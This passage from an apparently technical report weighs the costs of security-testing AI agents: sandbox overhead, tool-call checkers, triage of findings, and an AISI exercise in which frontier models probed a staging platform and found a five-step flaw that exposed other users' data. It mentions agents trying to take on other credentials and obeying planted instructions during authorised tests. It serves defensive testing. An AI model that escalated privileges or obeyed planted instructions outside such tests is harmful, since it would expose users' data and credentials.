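Sivaraman and colleagues started a container with three Python packages, including the large machine-learning library PyTorch, on a machine that had no copy of the image. The container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, and 15.0 of those seconds went on downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages. Restoring a snapshot with a package already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. A tester will therefore save more time by keeping a local copy of the image than by switching to a faster kind of sandbox.

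Testers can also start sandboxes before they need them. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training agents, found that this shortened the wait for a sandbox in which to grade the agent's work but used more reserved processor time. For a one-off test of 200 runs, waiting is probably better than reserving the extra processor time.

Isolation also slows the work, by an amount that depends on the task. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents deployed in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made reading files in sequence take 20% to 40% longer. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the difference.

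A coding agent spends more of its time on the machine. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that operating system work, as opposed to the model's, took 55% to 60% of the time in coding tasks, although it studied only one agent framework and one benchmark. In Moore and Zenla's tests, compiling the Linux kernel took at least 1.6 times as long in gVisor or Kata as in Docker. If everything a coding agent did on the machine slowed down that much, a run would take about a third longer. This estimate is pessimistic because most tasks are lighter than compiling a kernel.

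Even ordinary containers can slow programs down. Wang and Zheng found that the database Redis handled about 76% as many requests in Docker as it did directly on the host, while their own tool made no measurable difference. Writing files to a container's copy-on-write layer can be up to a hundred times slower than writing to an attached folder, according to *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*. A tester using such a layer to protect the host should expect a write-heavy build to slow down and allow for this in any time limit, or the agent may fail because the sandbox was slow.

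On the real host, the tester may want a program that checks each tool call before it runs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Agents* a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for one such program, which some of them built. That delay is negligible, but the program also stopped or held up 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 calls would be wrongly interrupted about once per run, and each interruption can change what the agent does next.

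### What AISI's staging exercise cost

In a two-week exercise, AISI had several frontier models look for flaws in its staging platform. The exercise is a rare public example of how money and effort divide between methods. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine and wanted to gain more permissions, read other researchers' data or steal credentials.

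AISI tried three methods, listed here from the least to the most human effort needed to begin:

- In source review, a commercial coding agent read the platform's private code and reported possible flaws.
- In autonomous probing, an agent worked inside the staging copy and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see. The team built this as a test in Inspect.
- In human-guided testing, a security researcher directed a coding agent, approved each action before it ran, and followed the best leads by hand while the agent kept searching.

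Source review was the easiest method to start but took the most human time. It produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", and sorting them required the most experienced engineers. An engineer who knew the code found that many were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design choices, and others described weaknesses that another part of the code already handled, which the model hadn't checked.

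Both methods that acted on the running system found a serious flaw in how the platform separated its users. An attacker could combine five steps to reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, the units of text that model makers charge for, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth.

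Those figures leave out staff time. At the illustrative £60 an hour, one person working full-time for two weeks costs £4,800, nearly five times the project's maximum possible token spend, and AISI used people from three teams. It didn't publish their hours or the number of confirmed findings, so the formula can't be applied to the whole exercise. But its experience with source review fits the formula well, with a low S, a high f × c and a low v.

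Testing on a monitored system can also create work for the security team. AISI's basic alerting product missed all the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. In a company where nobody had told the security team about the test, those alerts could have set off an investigation.

The exercise tested the platform and not the agents' safety, so it is evidence only about cost and method. Even that evidence may not fully apply to tests of agent safety, because checking whether a reported code flaw is exploitable takes different skills from checking whether an agent misbehaved.

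### Cheap findings, expensive checking

The UK government's hackathons on public code cost a similar amount. According to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams from nine organisations spent £13,000 on tokens over a month and identified 407 findings, or about £32 each. Other safeguards already covered some of these, so the cost per finding that needed action was higher. If checking each finding took an hour at £60 an hour, checking them all would have cost about £24,400, nearly twice as much as the tokens. According to the case study, agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them.

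The teams had models filter one another's work. One team passed each code repository through six stages, where later agents challenged what earlier ones had reported. A person still checked every line before passing a finding on.

Filtering a scan's findings can save review work, but it risks discarding real problems. Nian and colleagues searched OpenClaw's code for security problems without running the agent, using agent-audit, a tool that some of them had developed. It produced 680 raw findings and classed 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of those concerned the wide powers that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. The tool counted 31 of the remaining 65 as confirmed and left 34 for a person to review.

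At 20 minutes each, checking all 680 findings by hand would take about 227 hours, and checking only the 65 would take about 22. But the tool did the sorting, and it may have rejected some real flaws. If just 5% of the 615 rejected findings were real, it would have missed about 31 flaws, as many as the scan confirmed. A tester can estimate this loss by checking a random sample of the rejected findings. Checking sixty would take 20 hours, and if none were real, the share of real flaws among the rejected findings would probably be below 5%.

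Findings from running an agent are often easier to check than findings from code. If a dummy credential turns up on the tester's recording server, a search confirms the leak in seconds. Findings from an emulated run take longer to check, because someone has to judge whether the real tools would have behaved as the emulator did. These differences in checking time can matter more than the number of findings, and a tester should use a separate value of c for each method.

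### Restoring the system

An emulator leaves nothing to restore, and a tester can delete a sandbox or return it to a snapshot in seconds. A staging copy takes longer if other people use it, because they may have to wait while someone resets it.

On a read-only host, most of the restoration cost comes from replacing credentials. Creating a new key may take a minute, but the owner also has to find every program that used the old one. In the running example, the developer has to replace two cloud credentials. If each takes half an hour, replacing both costs £60 at the illustrative rate. The £400 in the table would cover about 13 replacements. The number needed is hard to predict because the developer may have forgotten some credentials.

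The developer also can't use her laptop normally during the test. If 200 runs take three minutes each, they occupy it for 10 hours. Running them overnight avoids most of the disruption, but then nobody is watching if a block fails.

### Flaws that the formula doesn't count

The formula does not penalize missed flaws. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tested two general-purpose code scanners on publicly disclosed flaws in OpenClaw. Semgrep Pro found 21.7% of them and CodeQL found 13.8%, for a combined 31.3%. Adding rules written for agent software raised Semgrep's share to 66.8%. The general scanners could still have a very low cost per confirmed finding, because they run quickly and the flaws they catch may be easy to verify.

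C also gives every confirmed finding equal weight. Twenty emulated runs in which an agent obeys the same planted instruction may reveal only one problem, while a single run on the real host might reveal a working key to a company's production system. A tester should merge duplicates before calculating C, and compare methods only where they look for the same kind of failure.

For a test with no confirmed findings, C is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Such a test may still be worth its price if it could have found the failures that matter. In that case, it makes sense to compare what each approach costs to reach a given level of confidence. Being confident that the failure rate is below about 1% takes 300 clean runs, which cost £500 in the illustrative emulator and £1,800 in the sandbox, excluding the cost of any false alarms. The emulator runs are cheaper, but they give evidence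 only about how the agent behaves with invented tools.
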